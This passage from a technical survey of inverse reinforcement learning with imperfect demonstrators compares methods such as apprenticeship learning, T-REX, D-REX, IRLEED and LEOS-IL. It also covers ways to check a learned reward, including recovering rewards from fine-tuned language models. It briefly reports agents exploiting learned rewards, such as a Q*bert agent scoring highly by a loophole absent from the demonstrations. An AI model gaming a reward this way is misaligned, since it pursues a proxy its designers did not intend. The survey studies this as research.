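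Lower limits need evidence as well, and one that is too high can also exclude the true reward without causing a contradiction. They are harder to compute with because, without an optimal expert, a minimum gap is not a linear constraint. Lazzati and colleagues' method, which tests one candidate reward at a time, can still use a minimum gap. When one expert is optimal, Poiani and colleagues show that lower limits on the other experts' gaps are linear, and so are the comparisons between pairs of experts that Kim and colleagues suggest.

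When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues advise tuning them, starting with mild values and gradually lowering them while watching performance on held-out data and the penalties for broken constraints. They acknowledge that the need for limits is a weakness of their framework and call for more principled ways to choose them. In both experiments they set every limit to 0.1, even in the grid world where one expert knew a single portal and another knew all 20, so the results don't show how much a poor choice would matter.

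Their advice works best where an outside score exists, as in the arithmetic test, where anyone can check whether the tool calls are right. If the only check is how well the learned reward predicts the experts, lowering the limits may make the experts look better than they are. An observer without an outside score can repeat the analysis with several limits and report all the answers. For the courier who takes B every morning, a limit of one minute gives $v \ge 3$, four minutes gives $v \ge 0$, and seven minutes gives $v \ge -3$. The evidence that the courier likes parks at all therefore depends on whether someone can rule out a loss of four minutes a day.

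## Learning from experts of unknown skill

Often nobody can put even a rough limit on how far an expert falls short of optimal. Methods for this case need other information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations, recordings from several people or knowledge of which outcomes are good. One of the oldest methods needs none of these, because it is guaranteed only to do about as well as the expert.

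### Matching the expert

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy $\pi$ can expect, so that its return is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a policy $\tilde\pi$ has totals within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, then for every permitted $w$

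$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The learner therefore earns within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return whatever the true weights are, and the argument assumes nothing about the expert's skill. For example, a courier who takes route B on 80% of days spends, on average, 13.2 minutes on the road and passes 0.8 parks. A robot that takes B with the same probability matches both averages, so it earns the same return as the courier whatever the park is worth.

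To find such a policy, the algorithm starts a collection with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when no permitted weights give the expert a margin above $\varepsilon$. Some random mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert closely enough. Alternatively, a person can inspect the collection and choose one policy.

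The algorithm uses the weights only to find the next policy, and Abbeel and Ng point out that it need not recover the expert's reward. They tested it in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the algorithm gave collisions a negative weight. In the "nasty" style, the human tried to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a positive weight for this style, and the learned driver scored slightly higher on the collision feature than the human (0.133 against 0.117).

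The formal guarantee needs many demonstrations. With $k$ features, the number that is certain to be enough, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

About 77,000 expert trajectories are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.5 on a return of at most 10, given 15 features and a discount factor of 0.9. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Each of the driving styles was learned from one recording, and in a grid world a handful of trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance.

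### Knowing which features are good

The matching guarantee also limits how much better than the expert the learner can do, so the learner does almost as badly as a bad expert. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this limit by asking the user for the sign of each feature's weight. The user must define the features so that more of each is never worse, for example by counting collisions avoided instead of collisions. The weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1.

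They treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy $\psi$, which may be a random mixture, and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the expert. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big],$$

and the algorithm guarantees a return of at least the expert's plus $v^* - \varepsilon$. To see why $v^*$ is never negative, suppose the opponent has to choose first, which by von Neumann's minimax theorem makes no difference to the value. The learner can then reply with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. The value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature at once.

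Suppose a courier's route, C, takes 20 minutes and passes no park. The observer knows only that saving time is good and that parks aren't bad. Each route gets two scores, the minutes it saves compared with C, divided by 10, and the number of parks it passes. Route A scores 1 and 0, B scores 0.6 and 1, and C scores 0 and 0. A robot that takes A two days a week and B the other five averages 5/7 on both features, so it beats the courier by 5/7 of a point whatever the weights. Since C scores zero on both, the answer would be the same if nobody had watched the courier. Syed and Schapire offer a version for users who have no expert, which sets $\mu_E$ to zero.

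Their driving experiment gave a similar result. A "bad" expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars and leave the road, and had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched that collision rate exactly. The game-based algorithm drove at medium speed, hit nothing and stayed on the road, as did the version without an expert.

Yet Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver also hit cars on purpose, and their algorithm inferred a preference for collisions. Syed and Schapire's algorithm cannot infer this preference because the user rules it out in advance by choosing the signs of the reward weights. The signs are therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Most people will accept this assumption for collisions, but it is harder to justify for parks.

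Even with the right signs, the method can't help the courier who takes route B because they believe A takes 17 minutes. This courier already passes a park on every trip, so no policy can improve on that feature, $v^*$ is zero and the robot copies B. $v^*$ is also zero for a courier on route D, which takes 17 minutes and passes the same park. B is better than D, but the two routes score the same when the opponent puts all the weight on the park. If the user is unsure of the signs and includes every feature together with its negative, $v^*$ is always zero and the method reverts to imitating the expert.

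Neither method identifies the reward. Each protects the learner against every permitted set of weights at once, so the learner doesn't need to know which set is true. That is enough to replace the courier on the same streets, but in another city the learner has no totals from the courier to match.

### Ranked demonstrations

To do better than the expert more generally, an observer needs some information about which behaviour is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, get it from a ranking. In their method, T-REX, someone orders the demonstrations from worst to best, and a neural network $\hat r$ learns to give the better ones a higher total. Let $\hat G_i$ be the total that the network gives to demonstration $i$. Training minimises a loss with one term for every pair in which demonstration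 $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$:

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\hat G_j}}{e^{\hat G_i} + e^{\hat G_j}}.$$

Each term is close to zero when the preferred demonstration has a much higher total, and large when it has a much lower one. A reward of zero everywhere gives a loss of $\ln 2$ per pair, so even a modestly informative reward fits better. Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest total reward under $\hat r$.

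The fraction in the loss is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two recordings. T-REX therefore still needs a behavioural model, but of the person who ranks rather than of the expert. This can help, because a false belief about where an action leads does no harm once the ranker can see the result. For example, if the mistaken courier doesn't care about parks and sees two finished trips, one that took 10 minutes on A and one that took 14 on B, they will rank A first. However, a ranker who consistently misjudges the results will pass that error on to the reward.

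On Atari games, the 2019 results were a clear advance over earlier methods. Brown and colleagues recorded 12 games by partly trained agents for each of eight titles and ranked them by their true scores. The T-REX agent beat the best demonstration in seven, for example by 221 points to 32 in Breakout. In the eighth, Hero, it scored nothing, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. (Each figure is the best of three training runs.)

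High scores didn't always mean that the learned reward was good. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 32,346 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, while the best demonstration scored 800. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. In Pong, the agent narrowly beat the demonstrations, but the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

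An IRL user has no true scores to rank demonstrations by, so the tests with less accurate rankings matter more. When paid workers watched pairs of videos and chose the better play, their majority choices agreed with the true order for only 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On a simulated hopping robot, it performed well despite random errors in up to about 15% of pairs. It also learned useful rewards when Brown and colleagues ranked a learning agent's attempts from earliest to latest, assuming later ones were better. Correct comparisons can still mislead if important ones are missing, as in Kim and colleagues' example.

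### When a learned reward beats the expert

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees improvement. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights limited as in Abbeel and Ng's setting, and is wrong by at most $\Delta$ in any state. Let $d_\Phi$ be the largest difference, on any feature, between the totals of the learned policy and those of the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$. The learned policy beats the average demonstration in the set $\mathcal{D}$ if

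$$J_{R^*}(\pi^*) - J_{R^*}(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; d_\Phi + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is the demonstrations' suboptimality gap, so a poor expert is easier to beat, but the reward must still be accurate. With a discount of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 in each state adds 2 to the right-hand side, so even a learner with the right feature totals is certain to beat only an expert whose gap is above 2. The condition explains when improvement is possible, but a user can't check it because both the gap and the error depend on the true reward.

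Rankings help make $\Delta$ small because each correct comparison rules out some of the possible weights, as an optimal expert's choices do. Under some simplifying assumptions, seven comparisons drawn at random from all possible ones would remove about 99% of the wrong rewards. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw comparisons that way in practice, because that requires knowing the true reward.

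### Rankings made from noise

The same paper introduces D-REX, which does not need a human ranker. D-REX trains a clone to imitate the demonstrations, then records the clone taking random actions at several different rates. It ranks the recordings on the assumption that fewer random actions are better, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs, it scored 973 against the demonstration's 188, and in the game Beam Rider it scored 7,220 against 2,216. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. D-REX's scores are again the best of three runs, and the Q\*bert agent won by exploiting a known loophole.

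The case for the noise assumption starts with a clone that takes the best of $|A|$ actions with probability $q$ in every state. If it acts at random with probability $\eta$, its chance of a wrong action is

$$p_\eta = (1-q)(1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

Brown and colleagues then assume a large number of actions, which simplifies this to $1 - q(1-\eta)$. In that form, more noise means more mistakes whenever $q$ is above zero. Without the simplification, the chance of a mistake changes by $q - 1/|A|$ for each unit of noise. Noise therefore makes the clone worse only if the clone picks the best action more often than chance would, and it improves the clone where the expert reliably makes the wrong choice.

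The mistaken courier, who places no value on the park, is such an expert. With only routes A and B open, the clone takes B every day and needs 14 minutes. At full noise it chooses either route with equal probability and averages 12 minutes, which is better. D-REX nevertheless ranks the random choice last, and the observer concludes that the park is worth more than 4 minutes.

With route C open, choosing among the three routes at random takes 14.7 minutes on average, so the courier now beats random behaviour and the noise assumption holds. But noise adds trips on A and on C equally often, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The reward that fits best therefore treats A and C as equal. Under that reward, ten extra minutes carry no penalty and only the park matters, so the robot keeps taking B. D-REX treats anything the expert does consistently as good, although it can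 discount occasional slips.

Brown and colleagues checked the assumption in their own tasks and found that the clones' scores fell almost steadily as noise increased. They needed the true scores for this check. Their demonstrations also came from partly trained agents, which may not make the persistent mistakes that people make.

### Estimating each expert's skill

If several people gave demonstrations and the record identifies them, an observer can try to estimate how good each one is. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called IRLEED. It assumes that expert $i$ pursues a distorted version of a shared reward $\theta \cdot f(s,a)$, with a personal bias $b_i$ and a personal level of precision $\beta_i$:

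$$r_i(s,a) = (\theta + b_i)\cdot f(s,a), \qquad \pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q^{S}_{\theta+b_i}(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q^S$ is the soft value from maximum causal entropy. IRLEED fits the shared reward, biases and precisions jointly to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. Its updates to the shared reward weight each expert's data by $\beta_i$, so erratic experts count for less. IRLEED becomes ordinary maximum entropy IRL when every bias is 0 and every precision is 1.

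The first tests used simulated experts in a grid world, five at a time with 40 trajectories each. Over 121 combinations of bias and precision, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL. With three biased and imprecise experts in Lunar Lander, IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the best expert's return, compared with 0.68 times for IQ, the IRL method it builds on. When the experts were good, the two methods did about equally well.

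The results with human players are less convincing. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined games by a trained agent with games by skilled people, and reported these average scores:

| | Space Invaders | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent's demonstrations | 1,285 | 14,760 |
| Human demonstrations | 1,801 | 17,340 |
| IQ, trained on both | 755 | 8,182 |
| IRLEED, trained on both | 910 | 9,336 |

IRLEED performed better than IQ when trained on the mixture, but still well below both sets of demonstrations. The human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and frame rate, and every method did badly when trained on them alone. The fitted bias and precision may therefore partly reflect the recording equipment rather than the skill of the players, who were the better experts here.

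The likelihood can't determine the reference point, because it depends on $\theta$ and $b_i$ only through their sum. Adding any vector to $\theta$ and subtracting it from every $b_i$ leaves the fit unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the true reward is not the only solution, that they can't guarantee recovering it, and that the shared reward could shrink to zero while the biases account for all the behavior. For the larger tasks, they add a penalty on the squared size of the biases.

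If the data reveal each expert's personal reward $u_i = \theta + b_i$, that penalty, $\sum_i \lVert u_i - \theta \rVert^2$, is smallest when the shared reward $\theta$ is the average of the $u_i$. An error that all the experts share therefore stays in the result, as it did with the averaged helicopter flights. If the depot's map lists route A at 17 minutes and all the couriers trust it, each behaves as if the park were worth seven minutes more than it is. Observing more couriers from that depot won't help, but observing couriers who use a different map might. The grid-world tests could not reveal this weakness because Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases from a distribution with mean zero.

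### A prior over the gap

Instead of declaring one limit on the expert's gap, an observer can give every possible limit a probability. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, assume that the expert is within some unknown $\varepsilon$ of optimal. They describe an earlier Bayesian model with the prior $P(\varepsilon) = e^{-\varepsilon}$, which makes large shortfalls exponentially less likely. Given demonstrations $D$, it assigns to each combination of limit, policy and reward the probability

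$$P(\varepsilon, \pi, R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid \pi)\,P(R \mid \pi, \varepsilon)\,P(\varepsilon)\,P(\pi).$$

The demonstrations enter only through the first factor, which concerns the policy. For any given $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, the probabilities of all rewards add up to 1, so summing over rewards and policies leaves

$$P(\varepsilon \mid D) = P(\varepsilon).$$

No number of demonstrations changes the observer's belief about the expert's skill. The prior over skill still matters because it replaces a single cut-off with a graded conclusion about the reward. Suppose the courier takes B every day, $v$ is at most 14, and every $v$ that keeps the gap within $\varepsilon$ is equally likely. The conclusion then depends on the unit of reward, so choosing the unit is part of the assumption about skill. If $\varepsilon$ is in minutes, the probability that $v$ is below 4 is about 8%. If one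 unit of reward stands for four minutes, the same formula $e^{-\varepsilon}$ allows for larger mistakes, and the probability rises to 24%.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis found this model hard to compute with, because it requires considering every reward under which a policy is nearly optimal. They replaced it with a simpler one, in which a single set of parameters determines both the action values and a Boltzmann policy. Their reported experiments use uniform priors, under which $\beta$ is "essentially a free parameter" that the user sets. In preliminary tests, a prior that penalised low values of $\beta$ did not improve the results, possibly because the optimisation became difficult. The published results therefore show that the method works well when the environment's dynamics are unknown, but not that it can infer an expert's skill.

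### One outside judgement, or the reward itself

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, come close to learning skill from unlabelled data. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes that every expert draws on the same two policies, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of expert $i$'s state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy, the expert's data follow

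$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a).$$

The method trains a classifier to predict which expert produced each pair. It uses these predictions and the current estimates of $\alpha_i$ to calculate how likely each pair is to be optimal, then updates the estimates and repeats. An agent then learns using these scores as its reward, and the method keeps refining the scores as the agent acts.

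The equation stays true if you swap the two policies and replace every $\alpha_i$ with $1 - \alpha_i$. Watching several couriers who favour A or B to different degrees might therefore reveal the two habits, but not which one is good. To settle this, Pan and colleagues ask an outside expert to judge a few state-action pairs. They reverse all the scores if most of those pairs are scored the wrong way round. They used five questions in their main tests and found that one question worked about as well.

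With six simulated experts whose shares of optimal data ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 on a four-legged walking task. The best competing method without access to the labels scored 1,744, and a standard method trained only on the optimal data scored 5,660. When the shares were all between 0.05 and 0.15, the first stage's estimates of them were off by about 0.03 to 0.13, and only 43 to 79% of the pairs it labelled optimal were optimal. The second stage corrected most of these errors.

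However, the tests favored the method. Pan and colleagues generated the data from exactly two policies, as the model assumes, and set the share of data treated as optimal to its true average, which a user wouldn't know. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the experts make equally often, because the model estimates that the action is equally common under both policies and gives it a score of one half.

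Other recent work uses the true reward to outperform the expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an agent that observes an expert's states while collecting rewards from the environment. The agent follows the expert where this seems useful and relies on its own experience elsewhere. It collected up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement-learning agent without an expert. This is a sensible way to speed up learning when a reward is available, but it avoids the problem that IRL is meant to solve, because someone who already has the courier's true reward can calculate whether B was a mistake.

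The methods that work without the true reward compare as follows:

| Method | Extra information needed | Guarantee | Error it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the expert | The relevant features | A return within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's | Any mistake by the expert |
| Feature game | The features and their signs | At least the expert's return plus $v^* - \varepsilon$ | A wrong sign, or a mistake that leaves some feature at its best |
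| T-REX | A ranking of the demonstrations | Better than the expert if the reward and policy errors are small beside the expert's gap | A consistent misjudgement by the ranker |
| D-REX | Confidence that noise makes the clone worse | The same as for T-REX | A wrong choice the expert makes consistently |
| IRLEED | Who gave each demonstration | None | A bias that all the experts share |
| Prior over the gap | A probability for each size of gap | Conclusions only as good as the prior | A gap the prior makes very unlikely |
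| LEOS-IL | Experts of differing skill and at least one outside judgement | Correct scores if the two-policy model and the estimated shares are right | A wrong action that all the experts take equally often |

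## Checking a learned reward without knowing the true one

People use IRL when they don't know the true reward, so they can't check a learned reward against it. They can instead compare the learned reward with other evidence, such as further demonstrations, simulated experts or the expert's own answers to questions. The easiest checks require only the recorded demonstrations and a computer, but they reveal the least about what the expert wants.

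### Predicting held-out demonstrations

The simplest check is to set some demonstrations aside, learn a reward from the rest, and see how well the reward and the behavioural model together predict the expert's actions in those set aside. A poor score means that the reward, the model or both are wrong. A good score is much less informative, because a reward that attributes a mistake to a preference also predicts the mistake well. For example, the ordinary Boltzmann model with $v = 7$ perfectly fits the choices of the mistaken courier, who thinks that route A takes 17 minutes, although the true value of $v$ is 0. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the runs that predicted behaviour best produced rewards that were nearly worthless.

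Held-out prediction is still useful for choosing a method's settings. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) used it to choose the discount factor, which controls how far ahead the assumed expert plans. Their simulated experts planned optimally with a discount of 0.99 on four kinds of grid. The researchers sampled 20 lower discounts, learned a reward with each from 80% of the data, and counted the states in the other 20% where the resulting policy differed from the expert's. In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the best discount was below the true 0.99. The policies selected this way were almost as good as those selected using the expert's action in every state.

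The explanation is a trade-off between overfitting and short-sightedness. If $\gamma_0$ is the true discount, $\gamma$ the one used for learning and $N$ the number of recorded state-action pairs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy's loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}.$$

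The first term grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, while the second falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at that discount, and Xu and colleagues argue that it also grows with $\gamma$. That claim is doubtful, because a reward that penalises every action the expert avoids can make any policy optimal at any discount. The trade-off doesn't depend on the claim, since the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is enough to produce it. The bound is far too loose to pick a discount by itself, because at $\gamma = 0.9$ the second term alone is 90% of the highest possible return.

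This result is good news for a user who only wants to imitate the expert. But the check selected the wrong discount, so the winning value should not be taken as a measure of the expert's patience. With plenty of data, one of the two algorithms also matched the experts well at very low discounts. At a discount of zero, a reward only has to score the expert's own action highest in each state, much like the greedy pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis. Such a reward passes the test because it copies the behaviour.

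Holding out a whole environment makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the user learns $v = 7$ and $\beta = 0.46$ from ordinary mornings and holds out the week when the city closed route A and signposted a 12-minute diversion. The model predicts that the courier takes the 14-minute route B on 91% of those mornings. The true figure is about 28%, because the courier knows how long the diversion takes and doesn't care about parks. A random split of the ordinary mornings would not have revealed this error.

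### Recovering a reward from a simulated expert

In a recovery test, the user chooses a reward, simulates an expert who pursues it, and runs the IRL method on the simulated demonstrations. The user can then compare the learned reward with the chosen one, using the STARC distance or the loss from pursuing the learned reward instead of the chosen one. This catches programming errors, features the demonstrations can't distinguish, and samples that are too small. It can't show that the real expert resembles the simulated one, who makes only the mistakes the user programmed.

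A simulation can still show how much a particular mistake by the expert would distort the answer. If the user gives the simulated courier the false belief about route A, a method that assumes accurate beliefs returns 7 when the user set the value to 0. This test doesn't show whether the real courier makes that mistake.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested whether machine demonstrators are an adequate stand-in for people. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for fooling it. The researchers varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents. Two of their tasks, in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail, had demonstrations from both a trained agent and a human operator.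 Write $D$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert. The best choices differed as follows:

| Design choice | Machine demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward for the agent | $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
| Showing the discriminator actions as well as states | Usually helped | Hurt |
| Size of the discriminator's hidden layer | Mattered little | Smaller was clearly better |
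| Discriminator's learning rate | Higher rates worked | Lower rates worked better |
| Regularisation, which limits overfitting | Less important | More important |

People pause to think, so the most common action in a state may be to do nothing. The human operators also decided when a task was finished, and some of their recordings ran past 200 steps, while every attempt by the agent lasted exactly 200. An agent may therefore be unable to match a person's recording exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this explains why the best reward for human data differed from the best one for machine data. The best reward for machine data corresponds to a measure of mismatch that can be infinite if the agent visits a single state the expert never does, while the measure for human data has a finite maximum.

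The task's official reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the operators also sometimes stopped before that point, perhaps because they already considered the door open. The researchers warn that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. Still, if an IRL method is tuned on simulated experts and then applied to people, some of its settings will probably be wrong.

### Choosing settings when no reward is available

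Researchers chose the settings for most published methods by looking at the true reward, which users won't have. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues measured how much this advantage matters in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021). They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated robot tasks, using behavioural cloning and two methods that learn a reward. They then simulated a practitioner who tries 25 combinations of settings and keeps the one that looks best by some substitute for the true reward.

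The best substitute was the distance between the states the agent visited and the states in the demonstrations. When the practitioner used it to choose both the method and its settings, the agent earned about as much as the demonstrator on average. Comparing the agent's actions with the expert's worked less well, and using the agent's total under its own learned reward was usually worse still. A high total under a learned reward is therefore not evidence that the reward is right. In the adversarial method, the learned reward also keeps changing during training, so totals from different runs are not on the same scale.

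Another option is to reuse settings from a task with a known reward, but this is unreliable. The adversarial settings that were best for a hopping robot scored 1.19 on that robot and 0.08 on opening a door, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average demonstration. Reusing settings from several tasks worked better, but not as well as comparing states on the task itself.

All the demonstrations came from trained agents, and Hussenot and colleagues leave suboptimal demonstrations as an open problem. Comparing states will work poorly for those demonstrations because it measures closeness to the expert. A robot that learns that route A takes 10 minutes and switches to it would score worse than one that repeats the mistaken courier's trips past the park.

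### Bounding the loss

A user may be able to tolerate an uncertain reward if the robot's behaviour would not be very bad under any plausible alternative. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quantify this risk. Their method estimates how far any policy $\pi$, including one written by hand, might fall short of the best policy under the expert's unknown reward.

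It first draws many rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$ at random, in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations. This step assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with a chosen reliability, which is $\beta$ in the notation used so far. It then calculates the policy's loss under each sampled reward, which is its suboptimality gap $Z_i = \text{gap}_{R_i}(\pi)$, and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. For a bound that covers 95% of the probability, one could read off the loss 95% of the way up the list. To allow for the luck of the sampling, the method goes slightly further, to position

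$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \right\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of rewards to cover, $1-\delta$ is the desired confidence and $z_{1-\delta}$ is the matching point on the normal curve. With 1,000 samples and both percentages at 95%, $k$ is 961 instead of 950. Finance has the same measure under the name Value at Risk.

For example, suppose an observer starts with every $v$ from −6 to 14 equally likely and sees the courier take B on five mornings out of five. A robot is about to start work in a district where the route past the park takes seven minutes longer than the direct one, and its designer wants to send it past the park. The robot loses $7 - v$ if $v$ is below 7, and nothing otherwise. With enough samples, the bounds are:

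| Assumed courier | $v$ is above this with 95% probability | Bound on the loss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$, knows the travel times | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, knows the travel times | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Chooses at random ($\beta = 0$) | −5.0 | 12.0 |
| $\beta = 1$, thinks A takes 17 minutes | −0.6 | 7.6 |

If the courier has the false belief and doesn't care about parks, the true loss is seven minutes, and the bounds in the first two rows are too low. More data makes the first bound worse, and after 50 mornings of B it falls to zero. The 95% figure holds only if the behavioural model is correct.

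When the model is right, the method does very well. On 200 random grids with optimal experts, the bound after one demonstration averaged 0.94 and was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time. An older theoretical bound gave 142.59 on the same data and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match it. Brown and Niekum also ranked three simulated drivers after a single demonstration of safe driving, and compared the result with a worst-case bound that looks only at how often each feature occurs:

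| Driver | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Brown and Niekum's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound rates the safe driver as the riskiest because that driver used the right lane more than the demonstrator did. The probabilistic bound ranks the drivers correctly because it accounts for what the demonstrator did when a collision was possible.

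The researchers then let the grid experts act at random 20% of the time. Bounds that assumed a reliability between about 1 and 10 still held, but those that assumed 50 often understated the true loss, because the method treated random slips as deliberate choices. Earlier studies had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations. Brown and Niekum leave choosing the value to future work, but note that other behavioural models can replace the Boltzmann model. It is sensible to calculate the bound under every model the user can't rule out, as in the courier's table, and plan for the largest bound.

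A large bound also shows where more demonstrations are needed. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it to request the demonstrations that should reduce the robot's possible loss the most. This saves the expert's time, but the new demonstrations come from the same expert, so they may repeat the same mistake.

### Evidence from outside the demonstrations

An observer who assumes the courier's beliefs are accurate can't detect the false belief from route choices, but might detect it by asking the courier a question. An observer who has inferred $v = 7$ could ask whether the courier would accept an extra six minutes to pass a park. The mistaken courier will say no. The wording matters, because the courier would answer yes to "Is B the better route?" for the same reason they take B every morning. Outside evidence is most valuable when it can't be affected by the mistake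 that may have distorted the demonstrations.

Corrections can work in the same way. If the courier watches a robot take route B, sees its arrival time and that of another robot on route A, and overrides the first robot, the reward is probably wrong. A lack of corrections is weaker evidence, since people may not notice a problem or bother to step in. Outcomes such as late parcels, damage and complaints don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure only part of what the expert may care about. The people affected by the result should also have a say. In a study by Basu and colleagues, student drivers on average wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did.

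Another check is to optimise the learned reward somewhere new. Suppose a district has a direct street that takes 10 minutes and a winding route that takes 30 and passes three small parks. With $v = 7$ for each park, the winding route scores $-30 + 21 = -9$, which beats $-10$, so the robot triples its delivery time. Even a courier who loves parks would probably object. The fault may then lie in the assumption that three parks are worth three times as much as one, which could not be tested in the original city because only one route passed a park. Optimisation favours situations where the learned reward is too high, as it did for T-REX's agent in Q\*bert.

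The user should write down beforehand what behaviour would count as a failure. Otherwise, if the robot wanders past three parks, the user can easily conclude that the courier likes parks more than expected and overlook that the learned reward may be wrong.

### Language models trained on a known reward

Fine-tuned language models are useful for testing IRL because their behaviour is complicated but researchers can know the reward behind it. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning on the scores of a second network, the reward model. Researchers who have the reward model can treat the fine-tuned model as the expert, run IRL on its answers and compare the learned reward with the reward model's scores.

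In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. Their IRL method searched for a reward that scores non-toxic outputs from the fine-tuned model above toxic outputs from the original model. The recovered rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. These figures measure agreement with the sentences' labels, not with the reward that had trained the models, which was itself slightly less accurate on those labels than the recovered rewards. Pairing non-toxic text with toxic text also strongly indicated which difference the reward should capture.

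The failures are more instructive. When the fine-tuning had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was right about 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The researchers' aim had been the same, but the model's behaviour no longer revealed it. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards and measured how often the results produced toxic text:

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
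|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Reward recovered from a well-tuned model | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered from a badly tuned model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, training with a reward learned from a poor expert was worse than no further training. The larger model's results are weak evidence either way, because even the original reward hardly changed it. Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight different rewards that classified sentences about equally well, though some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly favoured harmless text.

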